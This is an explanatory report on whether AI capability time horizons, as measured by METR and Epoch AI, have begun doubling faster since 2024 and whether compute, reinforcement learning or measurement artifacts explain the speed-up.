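# Doubling times in AI capability horizons: whether the recent speed-up will last or was bought with compute

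## What is a time horizon, and what could make it double faster?

An AI system's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. A system with a one-hour time horizon therefore succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a professional an hour. METR, a research non-profit, introduced the measure in March 2025 and found that the longest time horizon of any available system had doubled about every seven months since 2019. This doubling time has since become shorter. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put it at about 3.6 months.

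Whether the faster pace can last depends on what caused it. AI companies may have found better ways to build their systems, or they may have increased their computing power ("compute") at a rate they cannot sustain. The cause may also differ between two speed-ups. The first began in 2024, the year of the first reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate text (a "chain of thought") before they answer. According to reports from inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the second began in October 2025.

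### How METR builds the measure

AI developers usually report scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. Models now master each new benchmark so quickly that no single one can compare a system from 2019 with one from 2025. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by measuring a task's difficulty as the time it takes a human, which works for both trivial questions and day-long projects.

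The study uses 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person one to 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 take from one minute to about 30 hours and come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One nine-minute task in this group is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples the rules for converting data between two formats, then write a script that does it. The last seven are machine learning research problems, each set at eight hours.

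To time the tasks, the researchers had professionals with about five years of experience on average make more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in all. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts. This kind of average suits ratios, and for times of one hour and four hours it gives two hours. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks for which they had no usable human time. The professionals saw the same instructions as the AI systems and had not worked on the project before, so "one hour" means an hour for a competent newcomer.

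Each AI model made about eight attempts at each task, through a simple program that let it run commands on a computer. A scoring program marked every attempt as a success or a failure. Kwa and colleagues then fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 100% and 0%, to each model's results:

p = σ(β · (log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Fitting finds the h and β that best match the model's successes and failures. When t equals h, the term in brackets is zero and p is one half, which is why h is called the 50% time horizon.

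Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model in the March 2025 paper, makes a convenient example. Its 50% horizon was 59 minutes and its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds four times in five, was about 15 minutes. Call the first an hour. Fifteen minutes is then two halvings away, and a success rate of 80% needs the expression inside σ to equal about 1.4, so β is about 0.7. With those two numbers the curve gives a prediction for any length:

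| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 67% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 33% |
| 4 hours | 20% |

A model's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, so a model with a one-hour horizon fails a fair number of half-hour tasks and completes some four-hour ones. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) converts the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons into calendar time, calculating that if horizons double every seven months, systems will take about 14 months to go from completing a task half the time to completing it 80% of the time.

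METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it keeps its measurements, addresses two common misreadings of the horizon. AI systems usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do, so the horizon is not how long a system can work by itself. A 50% horizon also does not mean that a system has an even chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

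METR has since revised its task set. TH1 is the March 2025 version, TH1.1 is the larger January 2026 version, and TH2 is the November 2026 version. How much the choice of tasks can change the trend is a serious question, but the basic method is the same as in 2025. METR times humans on the tasks, has AI models attempt them, and fits a curve to the results.

### The seven-month trend

Kwa and colleagues measured 13 leading models released between 2019 and early 2025, and plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date. A straight line fitted the points well, and its slope implied that horizons doubled every 212 days (95% confidence interval: 171 to 249 days). GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had the shortest horizon, at about two seconds.

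The slope is more trustworthy than any one model's horizon. If the collection happens to contain unusually easy hour-long tasks, every model looks better than it should, and the line moves up without getting steeper. Forecasts also depend mainly on the slope. Kwa and colleagues calculated this for o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI with a horizon of 39 minutes. Reaching a month of human work (167 hours) would take about eight more doublings, or 4.8 years at the old pace. If o1's true horizon were only half as long, the date would slip by 0.6 years, whereas a doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years.

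The same paper contained the first hint of a speed-up. Both o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were above the long-run trend line, and the 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of 104 days. But only six models dated from 2024 and early 2025, and the team said the gap was hard to distinguish from noise. In a revised version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the 2024 figure changed to 143 days, which shows how little data it rested on. The revision also added o3, OpenAI's next major reasoning model, with a horizon of 110 minutes. That was far enough above the trend line that chance was an unlikely explanation (p = 0.006), but the doubling time for the whole period barely changed, at 207 days.

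### From doubling times to yearly growth

If the horizon doubles every d months, it doubles 12/d times a year, and so it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d). Small differences in d add up fast:

| Doubling time | Growth per year | A one-hour horizon, two years later |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 times | 4 hours |
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 11 hours |
| 4 months | 8 times | 64 hours |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | about 100 hours |
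| 3 months | 16 times | 256 hours |

Charts of the time horizon nearly always use a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances represent equal multiples. The step from one minute to two is as tall as the step from one hour to two. A horizon that doubles at a steady rate therefore appears as a straight line, and a shorter doubling time makes the line steeper.

A one-time gain can be distinguished from a lasting speed-up only in hindsight. Suppose that horizons are doubling every seven months, and that a new technique also multiplies them by four, once, over a single year. In that year horizons grow about 13-fold, and fitting a line to that year's data gives a doubling time of 3.2 months. The next year, growth returns to 3.3-fold, and horizons stay two doublings above the old trend. Much of the argument about the speed-up since 2024 is over whether it is a lasting change in the growth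 rate or a one-time gain that has arrived gradually.

### A second yardstick

The time horizon comes mostly from software tasks, so it helps to have a measure built from other material. The research group Epoch AI publishes one, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from 41 benchmarks into a single number, as Epoch AI's *Overview* explains. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* resembles METR's:

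expected score = σ(α · (C − D))

C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch AI estimates all three from a table of models' benchmark scores. Scores on two equally difficult benchmarks can respond differently to the same rise in capability. On ARC-AGI, a visual-puzzle benchmark, a rise in ECI from 140 to 150 lifts the expected score from 25% to 72%. On WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, the same rise lifts it from 39% to 59%.

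The ECI formula doesn't use human time. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the points have no meaning outside that scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes this as a trade in which the ECI can draw on many more tests because it gives up METR's readable units. This scale also means that the ECI has no doubling time. A speed-up appears as more points gained per year, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, lists detecting such accelerations as one of its purposes. Anthropic computes its own version, the AECI.

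### Where the compute goes

A developer can spend compute on a model at three stages. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents and code. The second is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a scorer rates the results, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make whatever led to good results more likely. RL produces reasoning models, and by October 2025 every major general-purpose model went through it, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. They saw the largest gains in fields where answers are easy to check, such as mathematics.

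In the remaining stage, people use the model, and the computation it does on each task is called test-time compute, or inference compute. For a reasoning model, most of this computation goes into the chain of thought.

A developer pays for pretraining and RL once and can spread the cost over everything the model ever does, but the cost of extra reasoning recurs with every task that needs it. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and goes on to perform ten billion tasks, so that training adds ten cents to the cost of each. If a hard task takes an extra $5 of reasoning, someone pays that $5 every time the model does one.

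### Three ways to buy a speed-up

"Bought with compute" can therefore mean three things, and each would end in its own way.

One possible reason horizons have grown is that users spend more per task, paying for models to reason for longer. The figure to watch is the hourly cost, which is what an AI system costs to do a task divided by the hours a skilled human would need. A $5 run on a task that takes a human two hours has an hourly cost of $2.50. If the hourly cost rises along with the horizon, it will eventually reach human wages, and beyond that point longer reasoning won't be worth the money for most work. In March 2025 it was usually far below that level. Kwa and colleagues priced human labour at $143.61 an hour, a Google engineer's pay, and found that more than 80% of successful AI runs cost less than a tenth of what the human would.

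Another is the expansion of RL from a small base. If a training run uses 99 units of compute for pretraining and one for RL, ten times more RL raises the total only from 100 to 109. Another tenfold increase brings it to 199, and a third to 1,099. A company that starts with very little RL can therefore make a few such jumps, but after that RL can grow only about as fast as total compute. Kwa and colleagues suggested early on that RL aimed at making models act over many steps might explain the fast growth since 2024, and that it might be a one-time boost from easy gains. On balance, they still expected such training to push growth above its 2019–2024 rate.

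Total training compute could also have grown faster than it used to. It was already growing quickly during the seven-month trend. Kwa and colleagues cite estimates that training compute doubled every six to ten months, and put the rise between GPT-2 and the leading models of early 2025 at 10,000-fold or more. Continued growth at that rate would explain only a continuation of the seven-month trend. For compute to explain a steeper trend, spending on training must have accelerated, and the effect would last only as long as companies could find the money, chips and electricity to keep accelerating or at least hold the new rate. Even in 2025, Kwa and colleagues were unsure there was room for many more tenfold increases in compute within five years.

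The rival explanation is software progress, meaning improvement from better methods and data with the amount of compute held fixed. For example, a training technique that reaches the same score with half the compute is software progress, and it doesn't require more compute as the horizon grows. Bengio and colleagues leaned towards this explanation, observing that the gains of 2025 had come largely without larger training runs. They took this as a sign that more clever techniques remained to be found. Their observation counts against faster growth of training compute as the cause, but longer reasoning or a shift of compute into RL would explain it just as well as better techniques would.

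AI-assisted research, which uses existing AI systems to develop their successors, could also speed up software progress. Each better system would help build the next, so the doubling time might keep shrinking even if the training budget stayed the same. Kwa and colleagues expected substantial automation of this work once horizons reached tens of hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which gives early measurements from inside the company, estimates that AI agents' success rate on research tasks that take humans two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. Outsiders have seen less. Anthropic opened its records to METR for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. AI-assisted research also uses compute, and by October the median OpenAI researcher was using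 $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

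## Has the doubling time shortened since 2024?

The doubling time on METR's tasks has shortened since 2024. The long-run figure is about seven months, while METR's estimates of recent growth, published in 2026, range from about three months to a little over four. Epoch AI found a similar change in its own index and in a set of mathematics benchmarks, but not in a fourth measure. There is much less evidence that growth sped up again during 2026, at least among publicly available models.

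### 2025: a faster trend or a single jump?

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR's data showed a doubling time of about 135 days for the year so far, compared with about 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days historically. Comparing just two models gives roughly the same 2025 figure. In December 2024, o1 had the longest horizon, at 39 minutes. Eight months later, GPT-5 reached 138 minutes on the TH1 tasks. That is 1.8 doublings, or one every 135 days. At that rate, horizons grow about 6.5 times a year, compared with 3.3 times at the historical rate.

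Most of the rise had already happened by April, however, when OpenAI released o3. METR later put o3's horizon on TH1 at 94 minutes. The horizon therefore doubled about every 100 days between o1 and o3, but about every 200 days between o3 and GPT-5. A one-time gain followed by a return to the old trend would have produced much the same pattern. If that is what happened, a sensible forecast for the next two years was a doubling time of around 170 days, somewhat faster than the historical rate but much slower than in early 2025.

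### What changed with TH1.1

In January 2026 METR replaced TH1 with TH1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. It also switched to different testing software, which had only a small effect on the results. METR then retested 14 models, 11 of which had been the best available when they were released. It kept the TH1 results for the three oldest models (GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5) because retesting them would have required major changes to the software.

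The new doubling times depend heavily on where the fitted line begins:

| Models included | Doubling time on TH1 | Doubling time on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The ranges in brackets are confidence intervals. METR gave none for the lines that start in 2024, which rest on the fewest models.

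The top row is a poor guide to recent change because it comes from a single straight line through seven years, which averages early growth with later growth. The doubling time can stay at 196 days even if the most recent points have begun to climb more steeply. METR did find that the line fitted slightly less well after the update.

The middle row is better evidence. With TH1.1, the interval for models since 2023 has an upper end of 161 days, well below the long-run figure of 196. With TH1, the upper end was 211 days, which was consistent with no speed-up. The change of tasks therefore made a probable speed-up fairly clear. It steepened the trend by lowering the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, while raising GPT-5's by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. METR explains that the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and it considers the new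 collection an improvement overall.

TH1.1 also weakened the case for a single jump in April 2025. Its estimates are 121 minutes for o3 and 214 for GPT-5, which implies a doubling about every 137 days over the four months between the two models, compared with every 200 days under TH1.

Other uncertainties in METR's method have less effect on the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for error in the human times, including the attempts in which people failed. The horizons of individual models changed considerably, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error of that size is too small to account for the difference between a doubling time of four months and one of seven.

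Close followers of these numbers still disagreed about how to read them. The LessWrong post *metr time horizons now 10x year* took the update to mean tenfold growth a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Tenfold growth is a doubling every 110 days, which falls between METR's figures for models since 2023 and since 2024. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, was more cautious. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes her forecast from January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The 2019–2025 trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median guess only to 24 hours because it was unclear whether the recent trend was faster. She soon thought this too low, as the title of her post suggests.

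### The leading models, one by one

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, overtook such forecasts. Its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, double that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from two months before, as Lee reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview, which reached roughly 16 hours according to the newsletter post *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. The table gives TH1.1 horizons for the leading models and, as a starting point, GPT-4o, which predates the first reasoning models.

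| Model | Released | 50% horizon (interval) | Doublings since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes (3–10 minutes) | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour (0.5–1.8 hours) | 3.6 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours (1.2–3.4 hours) | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours (2–8 hours) | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours (2.8–12 hours) | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 hours | 0.2 |
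| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours (5–66 hours) | 1.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | METR's estimate: May 2026 | roughly 16 hours | 0.4 |

The figures down to Opus 4.5 are from January 2026, before METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting in March. The small step from Opus 4.5 to GPT-5.2 is therefore approximate.

Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, almost exactly a year apart, the horizon rose from one hour to about 12 hours. That is 3.6 doublings, or one about every three months. At the old pace of one doubling every 212 days, a one-hour horizon would have grown to only about three hours in that time. The interval for Opus 4.6 is very wide, but even its lower end, five hours, is above that.

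Shorter stretches of the table are much less informative. From o3 to Opus 4.5, a period of seven months, the horizon doubled about every five months. It then doubled in the two months between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, but that estimate is too uncertain to show that growth sped up at the start of 2026. Those two months could contain anything from no growth, if Opus 4.6's true horizon is near five hours, to about three and a half doublings, if it is near 66 hours. The same uncertainty makes it hard to test the 170-day forecast from the previous summer. Starting from GPT-5's TH1.1 horizon, the forecast gives about 7.5 hours for February 2026, which is well below Opus 4.6's estimate but within its interval.

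The table is also incomplete. METR warns that its TH1.1 measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and it doesn't test every important release. In May 2026 it had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

In any noisy series, some starting year will make recent growth look misleadingly fast. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) guards against this by fitting curves to earlier models and checking how well they predict later ones. A curve that bends upwards only because of a few lucky points should predict badly.

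The study used four measures of capability. The first two are the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022, and METR's 50% horizon on TH1.1. The third is an index that Epoch AI built from the results of several mathematics benchmarks, ranging from school competition problems to the research-level questions of FrontierMath. The fourth is an index from WeirdML V2, the current version of the benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

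Epoch AI then fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas below, y is the score and t is time in years. For METR's measure, y is the logarithm of the horizon.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies about progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | The same rate throughout |
| Reasoning split | a + bt, fitted separately to reasoning and non-reasoning models | A jump, a new rate, or both |
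| Line with a possible bend | a + bt, with at most one change of slope | One change of rate, or none |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | A rate that rises more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | A rate that rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | A rate that rises as a power of elapsed time |
| Exponential | a + b·eᶜᵗ | A rate that rises by the same percentage each year |
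| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | A rate that rises without limit as the date t₀ approaches |

Some of these curves imply dramatic growth in the time horizon. If the logarithm of the horizon grows exponentially, the doubling time shrinks by a fixed percentage each year. A hyperbolic curve reaches an infinite horizon on a particular date.

For METR's measure, Epoch AI first fitted all eight curves to models released up to January 2024, used each curve to predict the results of later models, and recorded the errors. It then added the next model to the fitted set and repeated the process until it reached the end of the data. Each curve's main score was its typical error on models released in the six months after the last one in the fitted set. Epoch AI chose this window in advance because it was long enough to count as forecasting and short enough for the few years of data available.

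Epoch AI also ran the whole analysis on four versions of the data. One kept only models that set a new record, and another kept only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the records into a daily series. One of these drew straight lines between successive records, so that companies could not appear to progress faster just by releasing models more often. Epoch AI then removed observations one at a time, or a tenth of the daily series at a time, to see whether the ranking of the curves changed. The broad conclusions were the same each time.

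The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all provided strong evidence that progress had sped up rather than followed a single straight line from 2023. The split between reasoning models and other models was the best predictor across the three. Reasoning models started above the trend for other models and improved roughly two to three times as fast.

The jump was a one-time gain, so a line fitted across it is too steep. This may partly explain why METR's doubling time for models since 2024 is as short as 89 days, while the horizon doubled only about every 113 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons will keep doubling every three or four months only if the faster trend among reasoning models continues. By April 2026, Epoch AI had about a year and a half of reasoning models from which to estimate that trend.

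The test gives stronger evidence that progress accelerated than of how it accelerated. For any one measure, several of the upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well as the reasoning split, so Epoch AI declined to name a precise growth rate. The split also benefited from hindsight, since everyone knew by 2026 that reasoning models had mattered. The three measures that sped up all draw mainly on programming and mathematics, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three unrelated measures would be.

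### The measure that did not speed up

On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI offers two explanations. One is that the benchmark is unusually restrictive, giving models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Companies have not aimed their recent RL at that situation, so models may not have improved on it as much as they did elsewhere. The other is that the index includes only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, which makes a change of slope hard to detect.

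A separate analysis, *WeirdML Time Horizons*, converts the benchmark's results into horizons like METR's. These doubled about every five months from June 2023 to February 2026, and a single curve fitted the whole period well. The human times are a weak point because a language model estimated them. They are also meant to represent a typical AI researcher working without AI help, whereas METR let its human testers use language models on some of its longest tasks.

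WeirdML's five-month doubling time is shorter than METR's long-run figure and close to METR's average for the same years. On TH1.1, METR's horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling every four and a half months on average. The two measures differ mainly in when the progress came. WeirdML's horizons rose at an even pace, while METR's reached only five minutes with GPT-4o in the first 14 months and then doubled about every three months.

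The low scores of the early models therefore matter, because a lower starting point makes the later acceleration sharper. TH1 put the November 2023 version of GPT-4 at 8.5 minutes, and TH1.1 cut that to 3.6. However, horizons also grew about 12-fold from February 2025 to February 2026, and that growth does not depend on GPT-4's score.

### Why the timing cannot identify the cause

The best-fitting curve in Epoch AI's study divides models into reasoning and non-reasoning ones. That split doesn't settle what caused the first speed-up, because the term "reasoning model" covers several changes that companies made within a few months of each other. They used more RL in training, and their models began to write long chains of thought and use more compute on each answer.

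Suppose every model before a certain date had none of these and every model after it had all of them. One analyst credits the whole gain to RL, another credits it all to test-time compute, and a third divides it equally. All three would fit the same curve to the same data and make the same errors on later models, so choosing the curve more carefully could not show which of them was right.

The real division was less clean than that, and the changes are also connected by design, because RL trains models to write the long chains of thought that use test-time compute. Separating their effects requires experiments that change one and hold the others fixed, such as varying how long the same trained model can reason. Epoch AI's result is also consistent with better training methods.

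### Did growth speed up again in 2026?

METR's newest estimate of the doubling time is 3.6 months (Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026), using tasks from both TH1.1 and TH2. This is about half the earlier estimate of seven months, so it supports the claim that the doubling time has shortened since 2024. But it is a poor guide to whether progress was faster in 2026 than in 2025, because it comes from a line fitted over several years, which gives an average.

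If horizons doubled three times in 2024, three times in 2025 and four times in 2026, that would be ten doublings in 36 months, or one every 3.6 months. Four doublings in 2024 and three in each of the next two years would also make ten. A straight line fitted to either history would have the same slope, even though growth accelerates in the first and slows in the second.

What the new figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, adds therefore depends on when the fit starts. If it starts in 2023, the comparison is with TH1.1's 131 days, and the average pace has become faster since January. That could happen without any new speed-up, because another year at the pace of 2025 would give the slow months of 2023 less weight. If the fit starts in 2024, the comparison is with 89 days, and the average pace has become slower. If it starts in 2025, the pace is almost the same as that from Claude 3.7 Sonnet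 to Claude Opus 4.5. None of these comparisons clearly shows that public models improved faster in 2026 than in 2025.

Comparing the longest horizons from early and late in the year is no better, because they come from different tests. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on TH1.1 in February, and by November public models reached up to 27 hours on TH2, which is harder. Ignoring the change of test, that is 1.2 doublings in nine months, or one every seven or eight months, which is about the old pace. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the additions in TH2 as tasks that take humans far longer than the earlier ones, along with more open-ended work. The 27-hour figure is for the new tasks whose answers can be checked.

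A harder set of tasks can shorten every model's measured horizon even if the models haven't changed. If Opus 4.6 scored 4.8 hours on TH2, then 27 hours nine months later would match a doubling time of 3.6 months. That would require TH2 to shorten Opus 4.6's horizon by a factor of 2.5. The move from TH1 to TH1.1 shortened the horizon of one GPT-4 version by a factor of 2.4, so a change of that size would not be unusual. The sound way to measure growth over the year is to test the February and November models on the same tasks.

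The companies' own indices suggest different answers. OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is about 17% faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for leading models since late 2024, a modest difference between two indices that cover overlapping periods. Anthropic's index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, according to a METR finding quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. That estimate includes models Anthropic has not released, and the change is much less clear in public models alone.

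## Could the speed-up come from the way it is measured?

A flaw in METR's method can produce a false speed-up only if it affects recent models differently from older ones. Several flaws inflate the horizons of the strongest models. Correcting for them lengthens recent doubling times from a little over three months to between four and five, still much shorter than seven months. Other flaws concern the range of task lengths that models' horizons passed through around 2024, and their effect is harder to judge.

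### Running out of hard tasks

METR locates a model's 50% horizon between the tasks it usually completes and the tasks it usually fails, so METR needs many of both, but Claude Opus 4.6 failed too few. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 take a human eight hours or more, and none takes over 30. Once a model completes many of those 31, few tasks remain to show where its success rate drops below half. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and its upper end is more than twice the length of METR's longest task.

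A single task can then change the result a great deal. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one might have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours, the figure before METR corrected its curve-fitting, to eight hours or 20. More long tasks would help. When TH1.1 raised their number from 14 to 31, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But long tasks are expensive to test. METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers can take a month off to attempt one.

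The lengths of the long tasks are uncertain because METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and relied on estimates for the other 26. In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) compared estimates with measured times on tasks that had both, and concluded that about 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. A task estimated at 16 hours could therefore take four hours or 64.

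Errors in the estimated task times probably make the longest tasks look longer than they are, because overestimated tasks are more likely to end up among the longest. This inflates the horizons of the strongest models but has little effect on the others, so it could create a false speed-up.

METR estimated the size of this effect in two ways. It first treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowered the horizons of recent models by 10% to 15%. It then added artificial noise to the task lengths, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%, to seven hours and 38 minutes, but had little effect on models before Opus 4.5. METR has little confidence in the exact size of this correction and could not rule out anything from zero to 60%.

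### Other ways to draw the curve

METR's S-shaped curve is sensitive to failures on very easy tasks. For a strong model, it predicts near-certain success on a one-minute task. Real models occasionally fail such tasks, which makes the whole fitted curve shallower and moves the 50% point towards longer tasks. When METR edited the results for Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the edited results were strictly better.

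METR also tried 11 other ways of fitting the data. Reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. The alternative that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit made one small change to the original method, giving every model's curve the same slope. It puts Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 8.4 hours.

Another check was to drop the roughly 15% of tasks that METR has published, in case models had seen them in training. For most models the horizon changed by only 5% to 10%, but for Opus 4.6 it fell to seven hours and 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from a handful of machine learning research problems. On one of them, the success rate rose from zero for Opus 4.5 to 100% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the published tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are legitimate.

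The table shows how these choices would affect the doubling time between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, assuming they are 12 months apart. It keeps Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at one hour because most of these choices affect weaker models much less.

| Method | Horizon of Opus 4.6 | Doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours | 3.3 months |
| Same slope for every model | 8.4 hours | 3.9 months |
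| Correction for noise in task lengths | 7.6 hours | 4.1 months |
| Unpublished tasks only | 7.2 hours | 4.2 months |
| Unpublished tasks only, with the noise correction | 5.3 hours | 5.0 months |

Even the five hours in the harshest row is well above the three or so that the old pace would have produced.

A more thorough statistical analysis gives a similar answer. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted all the models and tasks together and allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. The doubling time on the TH1.1 data was 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1. Moss acknowledges that this interval is too narrow because the analysis treats the human times as exact. Moss also found that steady exponential growth fitted these data about as well as growth that keeps getting faster, so the evidence that the pace rose is stronger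 than the evidence that it is still rising.

### Errors in the human times

Most of these corrections concern the few models near the top of the scale. Errors in the human times could also distort the whole trend, but in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis they changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

The horizons were much less stable. METR averages only the successful human attempts, which probably makes tasks look shorter than they are, since many of the people who failed would have needed more time. Taking failures into account raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, so a one-hour horizon could really be closer to 25 minutes or to more than two hours. But such an error would shift the horizons of old and new models by the same factor, leaving the slope of the trend unchanged.

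ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible bias. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger programmers, an hour at the top of the scale represents more work than an hour at the bottom. Suppose the people who timed the ten-hour tasks worked twice as fast as those who timed the ten-minute tasks. A measured rise from ten minutes to ten hours is 5.9 doublings, but on a consistent scale it would be 6.9, so the true doubling time would be about 14% shorter. This bias would make the speed-up look smaller than it is. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

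### Changing the mix of tasks

METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its results. For example, moving from TH1 to TH1.1 shortened the estimated doubling time from 4.7 months to 3.7 for the period between the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, released two years later.

About nine-tenths of that difference comes from the older model's lower score on TH1.1. A task collection gives a steep trend if many of its tasks are hard, given their length, for early models but not for recent ones. METR added tasks to TH1.1 as they passed its quality checks, without a strict rule for the mix, so there is no correct version to compare it with.

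METR calculates its published confidence intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples of its task families, tasks and attempts, and fitting the curve again each time. The intervals are meant to cover uncertainty from the choice of tasks, but they only account for how much results would vary with other tasks of the same general kind, not for any change in the kind of task METR favours over the years. The 3.6-month estimate from Kinniment and colleagues draws partly on TH2, so it depends on an even newer mix of tasks.

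### Is reliability keeping pace?

If models were learning to complete an occasional very long task without becoming more reliable on shorter ones, growth in the 50% horizon would overstate their progress, and the 80% horizon should grow more slowly. On METR's curve, the ratio between the two horizons depends only on the slope, β, so both double at the same rate while β is constant. If β falls, the curve becomes shallower and the 50% horizon grows faster than the 80% horizon.

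In the original study, Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons and followed a similar trend. Opus 4.6 seemed to break the pattern, with an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes, roughly a tenth of its 50% horizon. The increase from the 15 minutes first reported for Claude 3.7 Sonnet implies that the 80% horizon doubled every five and a half months, much more slowly than the 50% horizon.

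Part of this gap comes from the curve, which has only two adjustable numbers and so cannot fit a model's results on easy and hard tasks separately. Better performance on the hardest tasks can therefore lower the estimated 80% horizon, as METR (2026) points out in a note on the limitations of time horizons. When METR gave every model the same slope, the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 rose to about 96 minutes. A shared slope rules out a lag in reliability, so this version can't detect one. But it predicted unseen results better than separate slopes did, which suggests that real differences in slope are small or hard to measure.

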